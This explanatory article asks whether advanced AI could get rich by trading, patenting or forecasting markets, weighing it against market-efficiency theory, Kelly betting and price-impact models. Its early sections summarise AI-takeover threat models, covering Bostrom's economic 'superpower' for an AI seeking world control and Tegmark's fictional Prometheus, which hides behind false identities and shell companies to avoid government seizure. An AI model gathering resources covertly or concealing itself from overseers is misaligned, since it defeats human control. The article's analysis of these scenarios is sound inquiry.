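# Could advanced AI get rich by trading, patenting or anticipating markets?

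## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have supposed that a highly capable AI system could make a fortune by thinking. It might forecast share prices better than other investors, act on news before they do, use facts they lack, or patent inventions that human researchers have not yet reached. This idea appears mostly in work on the risks of advanced AI, where making money is a first step because the system, or a small group controlling it, could then rent computers and hire people.

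The strong form of the claim is that an AI could quickly gain wealth that nobody else could match. The weak form is that AI gives its users some profitable edge, meaning an ability to forecast or act that lets them expect more than the market's ordinary return. If a pension fund earned an extra quarter of a percentage point a year with the help of a language model, that would support the weak form. It would be very little evidence for the strong form, which also requires the gain to be enormous, fast and out of rivals' reach.

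Compound growth makes the strong form tempting. A trader who gained 1% every trading day and reinvested it all would multiply the starting sum about twelvefold in a year of 250 trading days. At that rate, $1 million becomes roughly $250 billion in five years. The strong form depends heavily on the assumption that the trader could still earn the same rate with $100 billion, and its early statements mostly do not discuss it.

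### Early statements

One of them appeared in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article in The Independent by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The article was prompted by a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. Discussing systems that repeatedly improve their own design, they wrote, "One can imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers," and also mentioned manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand. They did not specify a sum, a period or a method. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. This is a reason to think smarter machines are possible, but it is less relevant to markets, where a trader's profit depends on what the other traders already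 know.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea more specific in his book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the book's sixth chapter for an online reading group, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity here means earning money to spend on the takeover, since stealing money falls under hacking.

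Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with an economic superpower could out-earn everybody by definition, so the open question is whether any system would come to have one. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted that greater intelligence generally brings greater power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power over the world. Bostrom had said that a supercomputer might be to a person as a person is to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse. Applied to money, his objection is that extra intelligence makes its owner richer only where a lack of intelligence was the obstacle.

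A later essay by Holden Karnofsky, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, relies on the number of AIs rather than on superhuman ability. Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 a developer builds a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates he used, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, or about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a quantitative trader, who trades using mathematical models. Karnofsky granted that it is "hard to say how quickly" such a workforce could make money in markets or develop new technologies, but he thought it quite possible that the workforce could amass huge resources fast.

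Karnofsky's figures describe a supply of labour, not how much that labour would earn, which probably varies by occupation. A hundred million programmers could work on a hundred million different programs, whereas a hundred million traders would all be looking for errors in the same prices. His argument does not depend on trading, since the copies could earn money at other work, but for the same reason it gives little support to the claim that AI could get rich by trading.

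The most detailed version of the claim is a fictional story by Tegmark. It opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Nautilus ran it as an excerpt titled *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a secret team inside a technology company builds an AI called Prometheus and sets out to make money as fast as possible. The team begins with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio. Posing as thousands of human workers, the AI's programs bring in more than $2 for every $1 spent on rented computing. The money doubles every eight hours until the team is earning almost $1 million a day. At that point the supply of tasks runs short and higher earnings would draw attention.

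The team next considers and rejects the stock market. After a crash, new rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) have narrowed its options, and the members conclude that trading, even with far better returns than other investors get, would earn much less than selling their own products. They plan to sell computer games, then abandon the plan for fear that the AI might escape through the software, and settle on films and series. Their media company takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three, a rate of more than $36 billion a year. Later, Prometheus floods the world's patent offices with inventions through intermediaries. Trading comes up again only near the end of the story, when someone unseen keeps outsmarting investment firms, and their once successful algorithms now do worse than index funds, which hold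 a whole market without picking shares.

The plot shows what a leading proponent of the idea found believable three years after the newspaper article, though its numbers are invented and aren't evidence about real markets. Tegmark made his fictional team rich mainly by selling work and entertainment, with trading playing a minor part. He also capped the team's first source of income and had the team hide behind false identities and shell companies, because it expected governments to seize the AI if they learned of it.

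In an undated essay, *The Awakening Marketplace*, Tim Tyler asked which line of business would produce the first machine superintelligence. He compared a search company, a government security agency and the financial markets. For the markets, which he called the "super trader scenario", he cited James Simons, a fund manager who used computers to trade and earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007. Tyler took these sums to show that work on trading machines would be well funded.

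Simons's income supports the weak form of the claim, but Tyler picked an exceptionally successful trader and left out those who tried similar methods and failed. It falls far short of the strong form, because six billion dollars in three years is small compared with the value of the world's shares. Tyler himself pictured a network of competing human and machine traders in many countries, with the machines' share growing over time, rather than a single winner. He thought that spreading trading across such a network might lower the chance of the technology helping "only a tiny minority".

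### Prices, short sales, alpha and patents

A share is a small part of a company's ownership, with a claim on a matching part of its future profits. Its price is the amount a buyer and a seller most recently agreed on. The price moves when people change their view of the company's prospects or of what those prospects are worth today. So a trader who foresees good profits gains nothing from that foresight if other traders expect the same profits and have already bid up the price.

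The simplest way to gain from a price rise is to buy. Someone who buys a share at $100 and sells it at $120 makes $20 before costs, and can lose at most the $100. To gain from a fall, a trader sells short, which means borrowing a share, selling it at $100, buying one back at $80 and returning it to the lender. The trader keeps $20 minus the lender's fee and any dividends due during the loan. A short seller's potential loss is unlimited, because a price can rise without limit. If the share goes to $250, the short seller has lost $150. The broker may also demand more money as security while the price is rising, and a trader who cannot pay must close the position at a loss, even if the price would have fallen as forecast a month later.

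Traders can enlarge both kinds of bet through leverage, which means using borrowed money or derivatives to hold more assets than their own capital could buy. A trader who invests $100 of their own and $300 of borrowed money makes 20% on their own capital, before interest, when prices rise by 5%. If prices fall by 25%, the trader loses the entire $100.

A profit does not by itself show skill, since most shares rise when the market rises. Investors use the word alpha for the return left over after subtracting what the risks taken would have earned anyway. A common way to calculate it is:

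alpha = portfolio return − [safe rate + β × (market return − safe rate)]

The safe rate is the interest rate on a very secure loan, and β (beta) measures how strongly a portfolio tends to move with the market. Suppose the safe rate is 4%, the market returns 10% and a portfolio has a β of 1.5, so it typically moves 1.5 times as much as the market. The expected return for that level of risk is 4 + 1.5 × (10 − 4), or 13%. A manager who made 15% at that risk has an alpha of 2%, while one who made 12% has an alpha of −1%, despite having beaten the market. A program that simply held technology shares through a boom could double its owner's money with no alpha.

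A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted it, usually for up to 20 years from filing. In exchange, the owner must publish how the invention works. The patent office compares each application with the prior art, which is everything already public, and should refuse an invention that is not new or that would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. If two people independently make the same invention, nearly every country favours the one who filed first. A patent brings in money only if someone will pay for the invention, and it does not guarantee that the owner may sell the product, which may infringe someone else's older patent.

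### Four routes and four conditions

The early statements mix several ways of making money that depend on different advantages. An AI could forecast prices more accurately than others using the same facts. It could also trade on news before its rivals, even if it understood the news no better than they did. High-frequency trading, in which positions last from microseconds to minutes, is the established form of this. An AI could also use information that others lack, such as data that only its owner collects. With inventions, the owner would file for patents before competitors do, then license them or sell the products, earning income from customers over years.

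On each route, the owner gets rich only if the edge exists, works at scale, and lasts, and the owner can keep the gain.

| Route | The edge exists | It works at scale | It lasts | The owner keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts | Prices contain errors that better analysis can find | Large orders do not push prices too far against the trader | Rivals do not soon get equally good models | Governments and exchanges let the trader go on trading and keep the profits |
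| Faster action | The system reacts to news before competitors do | Enough shares are on offer in the moment before prices adjust | Rivals do not match the equipment | Exchanges do not change their rules to remove the advantage |
| Information others lack | The owner knows something that matters and that prices do not yet reflect | The knowledge bears on large markets as well as small companies | The secret holds until the owner has traded | The law allows trading on it, which it often forbids for inside information (material facts not yet public) |
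| Inventions filed first | The AI produces inventions that are new and not obvious | Many of them find paying users | Competitors do not invent a way around the patents | Patent offices and courts uphold the rights |

Moderate doubts about each condition add up. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only 24% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because a larger gain gives rivals more reason to copy the method and governments more reason to intervene. The weak form of the claim requires only mild versions of the conditions, meaning a small edge that lasts a few years and that nobody minds. The strong form requires all four to hold on an unprecedented scale.

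An advanced AI's edge is least certain in forecasting. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters and chess masters are listed as performing well, while stock brokers, parole officers and astrologers are listed as performing badly. Shanteau attributes the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and quickly learns whether the forecast was right, but in fields without such feedback, long practice teaches people little.

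The brokers' poor results could have two opposite explanations. Share prices may hold patterns that people learn badly and a machine could learn well, or there may be hardly anything to learn, as in an efficient market, where prices already reflect the available information. Sotala accepted that errors grow as a forecast reaches further ahead, and that many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to reach further. He answered that these limits do not show that humans are anywhere near them. That is a fair reply about intelligence in general, but it leaves the question open for trading, because an AI would have to beat a market price that pools the judgment of many people and machines, which is harder than beating any one broker.

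Readers discussing Bostrom's chapter in the comments on *Superintelligence 8* raised the last two conditions. One imagined an AI that only traded shares and made trillions of dollars, enough to give its masters significant power, but noted that this assumes one AI far better than its competitors. Another replied that the world would never tolerate such dominance by a single actor and would sooner close the stock markets permanently, or make buyers come to the trading floor in person and sign on paper. That reply is a guess about politics, and a trader who spread orders over many accounts might escape notice for some time. But shares are legal claims, so an AI that had won nearly everything would keep the value of its profits only to the extent that courts, exchanges and governments still honoured them.

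## Can a market that people cannot beat be beaten by an AI?

The main economic objection to getting rich by forecasting is the efficient market hypothesis. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Eugene Fama, 1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. According to the hypothesis, nobody can use that information to earn more than the normal return for the risk they take. An efficient market can still be unfair, and its prices may later turn out to be badly wrong.

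Fama sorted tests of the hypothesis into three forms, according to which information prices should reflect:

- **Weak form:** past prices. If this holds, an AI cannot profit by looking for patterns in price charts.
- **Semi-strong form:** everything that is obviously public, such as announcements of company earnings. An AI could read every annual report ever published and gain nothing from it.
- **Strong form:** information that only some people have. Even a company's directors could not profit from what they know.

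Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms of the efficient market hypothesis, and limited evidence against the strong form. He called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true.

His evidence came from the investors of that time, using the tools they had. Fama noted that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently evaluate the available information more accurately than prices reflect it. An AI might be such an investor. People's failure to beat the market is therefore fairly weak evidence that an AI would fail too, although it suggests that any remaining pricing errors are hard to find.

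### Why good forecasting makes prices unpredictable

Paul Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), showed that prices would move unpredictably even if traders forecast well. Erratic prices therefore do not by themselves show that traders are foolish or that a clever machine could easily do better.

Suppose wheat will cost either $5 or $7 a bushel at harvest, depending on the weather, and traders think both prices are equally likely. Ignoring interest and payment for risk, a contract to buy wheat at harvest will trade at $6. Tomorrow's weather forecast might move that price to $6.60 or $5.40. If traders could tell today that the forecast would probably raise the price, they would buy today, and the price would rise before the forecast came out. In general:

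price today = expected final value, given what traders know today

price tomorrow = expected final value, given what traders know tomorrow

If traders expected tomorrow's estimate to differ from today's, they should already have changed today's. So the expected price change is zero, and only unforeseen news can move the price. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Samuelson then extended the result to prices that rise at a constant average rate.

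The result depends on what traders know. Suppose someone with a better weather model correctly puts the chance of $7 wheat at 80%, while everyone else puts it at 50%. The contract is worth $6.60 a bushel to that person, who can expect to make 60 cents a bushel by buying it at $6. Everyone else would still see a price that moves at random. Samuelson's proof explains why a market can look unbeatable to the people in it, but it doesn't rule out that someone with better forecasts could beat it.

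### Why efficiency is hard to test

To show that a market is inefficient, researchers have to find returns that are too high for the risk involved, which requires a theory of how much return each risk should earn. Every test of market efficiency is therefore also a test of that theory. Fama, speaking to Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, called this the joint hypothesis problem.

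Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates the problem using the capital asset pricing model, in which β is the only risk that earns a reward. Researchers have found evidence that this model and market efficiency aren't both right, but they can't tell from it whether investors misprice shares, the model leaves out some risk, or both.

The same doubt would apply to an AI's trading record. Suppose an AI fund with a β of 1 beats the market by 4 percentage points a year for ten years. The usual formula gives it an alpha of 4%. But the fund may have earned the extra 4% by selling insurance against market crashes during ten years without one, in which case that return is payment for covering losses that have not happened yet.

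This problem is most serious for small gains. An extra quarter of a percentage point a year could easily be the reward for a risk that nobody measured, but a steady gain of 1% a day would be too large to explain that way. Evidence for the strong form of the claim about AI would therefore be much harder to dismiss.

Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, also discuss Jarrow and Larsson's definition of efficiency, which does not depend on a particular theory of risk. Under this definition, a single arbitrage (a profit with no possibility of loss) disproves efficiency. An AI that found one would have beaten the market on any theory of risk. But most trading strategies can lose money, so this test would settle only a few cases.

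### Why some reward for analysis must remain

If prices already reflected everything, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, but without research there would be little for prices to reflect. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built a model of this puzzle. It contains a safe asset and a risky one, whose return has two parts:

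return = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ (theta) by paying a cost c, for instance by hiring analysts, but nobody can learn ε (epsilon) in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the asset's price, but they know from experience how prices relate to returns.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high and less when it is low, which moves the price.
2. Other traders can therefore learn something about θ from the price. If the price revealed θ completely, they would know as much as the traders who paid.
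3. Each paying trader would then be better off saving the money and reading the price.
4. If they all stopped paying, the price would contain no information about θ. A single trader could then gain by paying for it, as long as c was low enough.
5. So there is no stable outcome in which prices contain all the information that is costly to gather.

Noise makes a stable outcome possible. In the model, the supply of the risky asset varies at random, so a trader who sees a high price can't tell whether informed traders have good news or the asset is in short supply. Other models use "noise traders", who trade for reasons unrelated to information. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as a theoretical assumption that economists introduced to solve basic problems of this kind. Because noise hides part of θ, traders who paid to learn θ can earn back their costs at the expense of those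 who did not.

The equations also show how large the remaining advantage is. When some traders pay for research and others do not, the following holds:

(uncertainty after seeing only the price) ÷ (uncertainty after learning θ) = e^(2ac)

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, e is about 2.718, and uncertainty means the variance of the return. If a × c is 0.05, traders who see only the price face about 10.5% more uncertainty than those who paid for research. Halving the cost of research cuts the gap to about 5%. So if AI made analysis cheaper for everyone, prices would become more informative and the market harder to beat.

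In this model, trade also almost stops as the information for sale becomes nearly perfect. Prices then reveal almost everything, so traders disagree too little to do much business, and an informed trader has few people to trade with.

However, Grossman and Stiglitz assume that everyone can buy the same information at the same cost, and that each trader is too small to affect the price. Neither assumption would hold for a company whose AI was far better than anyone else's. The AI might predict part of ε, and rivals could not buy that prediction at any price. The model gives a good reason to expect modest rewards for ordinary analysts, but it doesn't limit what one exceptionally good analyst could earn.

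### Efficient for whom?

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) proposes calling a market efficient only with respect to given resources, such as memory or computing time, if no strategy limited to those resources can make a profit. A hedge fund with powerful computers might then profit in a market that is efficient for someone trading at home.

They worked out the case of memory, which they measured as the number of past price changes a strategy can use. One of their examples is a price whose daily changes repeat this pattern:

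−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2

A trader who remembers only two days sees the sequence −1, 1 three times in each cycle. A fall follows it twice and a rise once, so this trader's best bet is a fall, which is right two times out of three. A trader who remembers five days can work out the position in the cycle and predict every change.

They also proved that for any length of memory, there is a market that is efficient for traders with that memory but not for traders who remember one step more. In the proof for a memory of two days, the price moves by +1 or −1 with equal probability on each of three days, and the change on the fourth day is the product of those three changes. A trader who remembers only two of them can't predict the fourth day, because the missing change is equally likely to make the product +1 or −1, but a trader who remembers all three predicts it correctly every time.

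Simple traders can create extra profits for more capable ones. Hasanhodzic and colleagues constructed a market in which the best long-memory strategy scores 2 points per cycle (correct predictions minus wrong ones). If a short-memory trader acts first, a long-memory strategy can score 4. The short-memory trader's orders slightly change one of two price moves that had been the same size, so the long-memory trader can tell them apart and predict what comes after each. If another long-memory trader acts first, both moves change by the same amount and the extra profit disappears.

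This suggests that a capable AI might exploit traces left by simpler trading programs, but it isn't evidence that real markets contain such traces. The proof uses a specially designed market where traders act in turn and pay no costs. The same definition allows for markets that are efficient at every level of memory. If each price change is like a fair coin toss, remembering a million past changes doesn't help predict the next one. An AI with more memory and computing power could therefore beat the market only if prices contain a pattern too complicated for existing traders to detect.

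Barucca and Morone apply a similar idea to AI. They imagine traders who all have the same information but differ in how well they turn it into probabilities and trades. Better traders can profit without any private information. Barucca and Morone expect cheap AI models to raise the standard that every trader must meet, but they did not test this hypothesis on market data.

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a related definition, calling an agent efficient relative to you if you can't predict its errors. A superintelligent AI would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But you should not expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high, since it could use the same reasoning as you to correct the estimate. Yudkowsky compares this to heavily traded shares, whose prices often turn out to be wrong in ways that people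 could not reliably have predicted.

By his definition, an AI that was efficient relative to all of humanity would forecast at least as well as any human institution, including markets. Its forecasts might be no better than market prices, though. If existing traders had already found nearly everything that anyone could find, even a superintelligent AI would have only a small edge.

Alexei Andreev, who co-founded a cryptocurrency hedge fund, argued in a 2020 talk that market efficiency is a matter of degree and depends on the trader's strategy, the opponents and the structure of the market. He thought a superintelligent AI with only public prices would still outperform most human traders. This seems likely, but outperforming most traders is easier than beating the market price.

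### Could an AI have made 20% a year from one share?

Some participants in online debates about AI risk go further and argue that large share markets were not even close to efficient in the weak form. They say that investors in a typical large company between 2010 and 2020 could not reasonably have required a return of more than 20% a year, but a good enough superintelligence could have earned far more by trading that company's shares alone, perhaps using only their past prices.

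A trader could make large profits while often being wrong. Suppose that a share rises or falls by 1% every day, and that a trader bets all their money on its direction each morning. Over 250 trading days, being right 54% of the time would typically earn about 20%, before trading costs. Being right 64% of the time would roughly double the money.

But the argument assumes that an AI could reach 54% on such a share. With hindsight, anyone can describe trades that would have made a fortune, just as anyone can describe winning bets on coin tosses that no intelligence could have predicted. Whether past prices contained enough information to reach 54% is an empirical question. Many well-funded firms were already looking for patterns in those prices, and if a 54% strategy had been easy to find, they would probably have used it until it stopped working.

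The conclusion also implies that a market is efficient only relative to particular traders. Share prices in 2010–2020 could have been efficient relative to everyone who was trading and still inefficient relative to a superintelligence. Fama's hypothesis described the market as it existed, with the investors it had, so people who call the market efficient and people who expect an AI to beat it may both be right.

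Another problem with using the historical record in this way is that people and programs produced its prices without a superintelligence among them. An AI trading large sums at the time would have moved those prices, and other traders would have reacted to it.

### What could an AI find that others have missed?

The answer depends largely on how much of ε would remain unknowable to a very capable AI. Some of what looks unpredictable today could be inferred from public records that nobody has read or put together. A supplier's court filing, a set of customs records and a footnote in an annual report might together show that a manufacturer is about to lose its largest customer. An AI that can read millions of documents has its clearest advantage here, because the main obstacle for people is how long the reading takes.

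Other facts exist, but a trader cannot observe them. A drug company may have unreleased trial results, or a fund may have decided to sell a large holding tomorrow. An AI might guess some of these facts from clues such as a sudden change in hiring. If the available data contain no clues, thinking harder would not help, and the AI would need access to the information itself.

Many events that move prices are not yet settled. A judge may not have made up her mind about a case, or an earthquake may damage a factory next month. Perfect measurements of the whole world might make some of these events predictable, but no trader has them. Share prices also depend on how other traders will respond to events, including the AI's own orders.

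Most price movement may therefore be impossible for any AI to predict, but that would not rule out a large percentage return. In the example of a share that moves by 1% a day, forecasts that are right 54% of the time account for only about 0.6% of the variance in its price changes. More than 99% of the variance could be unpredictable in principle, and the trader would still make 20% a year before costs.

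Research on what moves share prices also leaves the question open. Richard Roll in 1988, and David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers in 1989, found that known news explained only a modest part of the movement in share prices, even with hindsight. A believer in AI trading can say that the unexplained part includes public information that the researchers did not count as news, or the mistakes and moods of other traders, which an AI could learn to predict.

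A sceptic can reply that the same price movements may reflect private information or random orders, which no one could discover from public sources. Explaining a price change afterwards is also much easier than predicting it. Even if news accounted for every movement, a trader would still have to forecast the news.

If traders' moods push a price too high or too low, it should tend to move back, and an AI could profit from the reversal without knowing what caused the original move. If private information moved the price, it should tend to stay where it is, and an AI could profit only if it got that information before other traders acted on it.

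## How much money could better forecasts take out of a market?

An AI that found errors in market prices could grow a small account faster if its forecasts were more accurate and it could place more separate bets. The maximum size of the account would depend mostly on how far the AI's own orders moved prices against it.

### Growth when trades do not move prices

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how fast a gambler's money grows when he knows more than the people he bets against. Kelly's gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds, so a winning $1 stake earns $1. If the wire is never wrong, he should bet everything each time. His money then doubles with every game, so $1 would grow to more than $1 trillion after forty games.

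Suppose instead that the wire is right only 55% of the time. If he still bets everything, ten games multiply his money by about 2.6 on average. But that average comes entirely from a 0.25% chance of winning all ten, and otherwise he ends up with nothing. Kelly showed that money grows fastest in the long run if the gambler always stakes the same fraction of it:

fraction to stake = q − p

growth, in doublings per bet = 1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p

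Here q is the chance of winning and p the chance of losing. With a 55% chance of winning, the gambler stakes 10% of his money on each bet. His money then grows by about 0.5% a bet and doubles roughly every 138 bets. If he staked 20%, his losses would cancel his gains. Even at the best stake, this way of betting is very risky in the short term, according to *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015).

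Kelly's growth formula is also the standard measure of how much information, in bits, each message carries about the result. So at fair odds, the information in the forecasts limits how fast a forecaster's money can keep growing. Extra intelligence helps only if it extracts more information, and for an even bet the maximum is one bit, which doubles the money with each bet.

Markets offer many bets at once, which makes even very weak forecasts valuable. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" (1989) puts it this way:

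information ratio = forecast correlation × √(number of independent bets a year)

The information ratio is a fund's yearly return above its benchmark, divided by the volatility of that extra return. A correlation of 0.02 between forecasts and outcomes corresponds to being right about the direction of a price roughly 50.6% of the time. Over 10,000 independent bets a year, that correlation gives an information ratio of 0.02 times the square root of 10,000, or 2. A fund with that ratio would fall behind its benchmark in about one year out of 44.

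An AI that could follow thousands of companies with equal care would have a real advantage here. But 10,000 trades are rarely 10,000 independent bets, since buying a hundred oil companies is largely one bet on the price of oil. Skill also varies over time, so *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes calculating the information ratio by dividing the average forecast correlation by its standard deviation. Suppose the correlation averages 0.02 a year, but the forecaster's true skill varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.02. The information ratio for 10,000 independent bets then falls from 2 to about 0.9, and adding more bets to the same strategy could raise it only slightly.

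These rules don't account for how much money the forecaster has, and people sometimes apply them to any sum. A participant in an online debate about AI claimed that a general AI could make 2% a day by combining many sources of information and anticipating other traders' moves. At that rate, $1 million would grow to about $147 million after one year of 252 trading days, about $22 billion after two years and more than $3 trillion after three. The AI would then have to earn around $60 billion a day to keep up the same rate. Another participant accepted that such returns were possible for a small account, but expected them to become much harder as the account grew.

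Kelly himself noted that his result requires the gambler to reinvest his profits, which is the condition that fails here. If the gambler's wife let him bet only one dollar a week, his money would grow by a similar amount each week instead of compounding. Kelly also noted that when people keep betting on an outcome with generous odds, the odds get worse, and he thought the same probably happened in stock market speculation.

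### How orders give information away

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the standard model of how this happens. One informed trader knows exactly what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers, who quote prices and trade with everyone, see only the total of all orders and cannot tell whose they are. They compete with each other, so they set the price equal to their best estimate of the share's value:

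price = starting price + λ × (informed order + noise orders)

The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly orders move the price. If the share is worth v and starts at p₀, the informed trader who buys x shares expects a profit of:

(v − p₀ − λx) × x

Each extra share adds to the profit but makes all the others dearer. The best order is x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2λ, which on average moves the price halfway to the true value. The market makers know that the informed trader behaves like this and choose λ accordingly. Averaged over all the values the share might have, the result is:

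expected profit = ½ × (volatility of noise trading) × (uncertainty about value)

Suppose noise traders' net orders typically amount to a million shares in either direction, and the share's value is uncertain by about $2. The informed trader then expects to make ½ × 1,000,000 × $2, or $1 million.

The trader's wealth does not appear in this formula, so someone with $1 trillion would make the same $1 million as someone with just enough money to place the order. Greater intelligence wouldn't help either, because the trader already knows the exact value. If the trader's forecasts are imperfect and the market makers know how good they are, the expected profit is proportional to the correlation between the forecasts and the true value. With a correlation of 0.02, the trader would expect to make $20,000. Going from that forecast to perfect knowledge would raise the expected profit only fiftyfold.

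Kyle found that an informed trader's expected profit doubles if the trader can spread the order over a continuous series of small trades instead of placing it all at once. By the end of trading, the price reflects everything the trader knew. The profit comes entirely from the noise traders' losses, and it doubles if noise trading doubles.

This is a simplified market with only one informed trader, but it explains why profits stop growing. An informed trader's orders reveal information to the rest of the market, and larger orders reveal more.

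### The square-root law

Real markets also make large orders expensive, though the relationship is different from the straight line in Kyle's model. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones and execute them over hours or days. On average, the whole order moves the price by:

price change = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Q is the size of the order, V is the market's daily trading volume, σ (sigma) is the typical daily price change, and Y is a number near 1. For a share that typically moves 2% a day, with Y = 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2%. An order 100 times as large moves it ten times as much.

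Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, call this law one of the most robust regularities in the study of how markets work. It holds across asset types and time periods, typically for orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume. Trading more slowly does not seem to lower the cost much, since an order executed at 0.1% of market volume has essentially the same impact as one of equal size executed at 1%.

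In the largest test, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) studied every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. They estimated the exponent relating price impact to order size, which should be 0.5 if the law is right. The average across 2,299 samples of individual stocks was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small known bias. A separate analysis of 1,293 active traders gave an average of 0.493.

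Estimates of Y vary more. In Tokyo it averaged 0.84 when Sato and Kanazawa grouped the orders by stock, and 1.50 when they grouped them by trader. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, got 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for anonymous data that can lump several traders' orders together. The Tokyo figures deserve more weight, because Vasaikar is a single independent researcher who studied one stock. These differences matter because the profit from a given edge depends on 1 ÷ Y².

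Whether a sufficiently clever AI could avoid this cost by disguising its orders depends partly on why the law holds, which is still disputed. One explanation is that other traders recognise patterns in a participant's orders and adjust to them, in which case better disguise might help. Bouchaud and colleagues doubt this, because markets would have to be implausibly good at working out which anonymous orders belong together. They suspect the law follows from the volumes that buyers and sellers have to exchange. If they are right, an AI that buys a tenth of a day's volume will push up the price however well it hides its orders. The Tokyo evidence supports their view, since traders with very different strategies seem to face the same square-root relationship.

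### What the best trade would earn

The law makes it possible to estimate what a forecast is worth. Suppose a trader correctly expects a share to return α more than its current price implies. The following calculation charges the full price change on every dollar traded:

profit = αQ − YσQ√(Q ÷ V)

A larger order earns α on more dollars but pays a higher cost on all of them. Setting the gain from the last dollar equal to its cost gives:

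best trade: Q ÷ V = (2α ÷ 3Yσ)²

profit from the best trade = αQ ÷ 3

At this size, the trader loses two-thirds of the edge by moving the price and keeps one-third. In *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) found the same two-thirds loss in a more detailed model, where the effect of each trade fades over time. They also fitted the model to about 190,000 large futures orders by the investment firm Capital Fund Management and found that price impact grows with order size to the power of 0.48, close to a square root.

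For example, suppose $1 billion of a share trades each day, its price rises or falls by 2% daily, and Y is 1. A trader who predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time has an average edge of 0.2%. At 75% accuracy the edge is 1%, and at 100% it is 2%.

| Right about direction | Edge (α) | Best trade | Profit per day from one share | Profit per year from 1,000 such shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
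| 55% | 0.2% | $4.4 million | $3,000 | $0.75 billion |
| 75% | 1% | $111 million | $370,000 | $93 billion |
| 100% | 2% | $444 million | $3 million | $750 billion |

Profit rises with the cube of the edge, because a better forecast earns more per dollar and also justifies a much larger order. A trader with ten times the edge makes a thousand times the profit. This is the best mathematical argument for expecting a very capable AI to earn far more than today's traders. In Kyle's model, however, profit rises only in proportion to forecasting skill, because market makers know they face a better-informed trader and move prices more in response to orders. The cubic relationship assumes that other traders would respond to the AI's orders as they do to anyone else's, which would probably become less true as the AI's reputation grew.

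In the example, the account could grow by 2% a day for only one year. By then, the initial $1 million would have become $147 million, and the account would need to make nearly $3 million a day to keep growing at that rate. Someone with perfect foresight could make no more than that from this share, even if they borrowed the rest of the money for the $444 million trade. From then on, the account could grow by at most about $750 million a year on this share, instead of multiplying by 147 each year.

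The AI would therefore need more shares. In the same online debate, one participant pointed out that if a $10 drug stock is really worth $20, only a limited number of shares are for sale between those prices. Another replied that an AI with more computers could find the next mispriced stock. Both are right, so the total volume of the markets limits how much the AI could make.

The last column of the table assumes $1 trillion of trading a day, spread over 1,000 identical shares. That is a round figure that roughly matches trading in US shares in recent years. Profit is proportional to volume, so readers with a better figure can scale the results. If the AI's forecasts were 55% accurate for every share on every day, it would make about $0.75 billion a year, compared with the $2.8 billion that James Simons earned in 2007. At 75% accuracy, it would make about 33 times as much as Simons did.

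But this calculation leaves out several things, and most of them would lower the profit:

- **Closing the position.** A trader who bets on tomorrow's price has to sell again tomorrow. If selling costs as much as buying, the best trade and its profit both fall to a quarter. The 75% forecaster would then make about $23 billion a year.
- **Trades that resemble each other.** Buying many similar shares at once moves the prices of all of them. Yesterday's orders may also still be affecting today's price.
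- **Very large orders.** The 75% forecaster would trade 11% of the market's volume every day, and the perfect forecaster 44%, while the evidence for the law mostly stops at about 10%.
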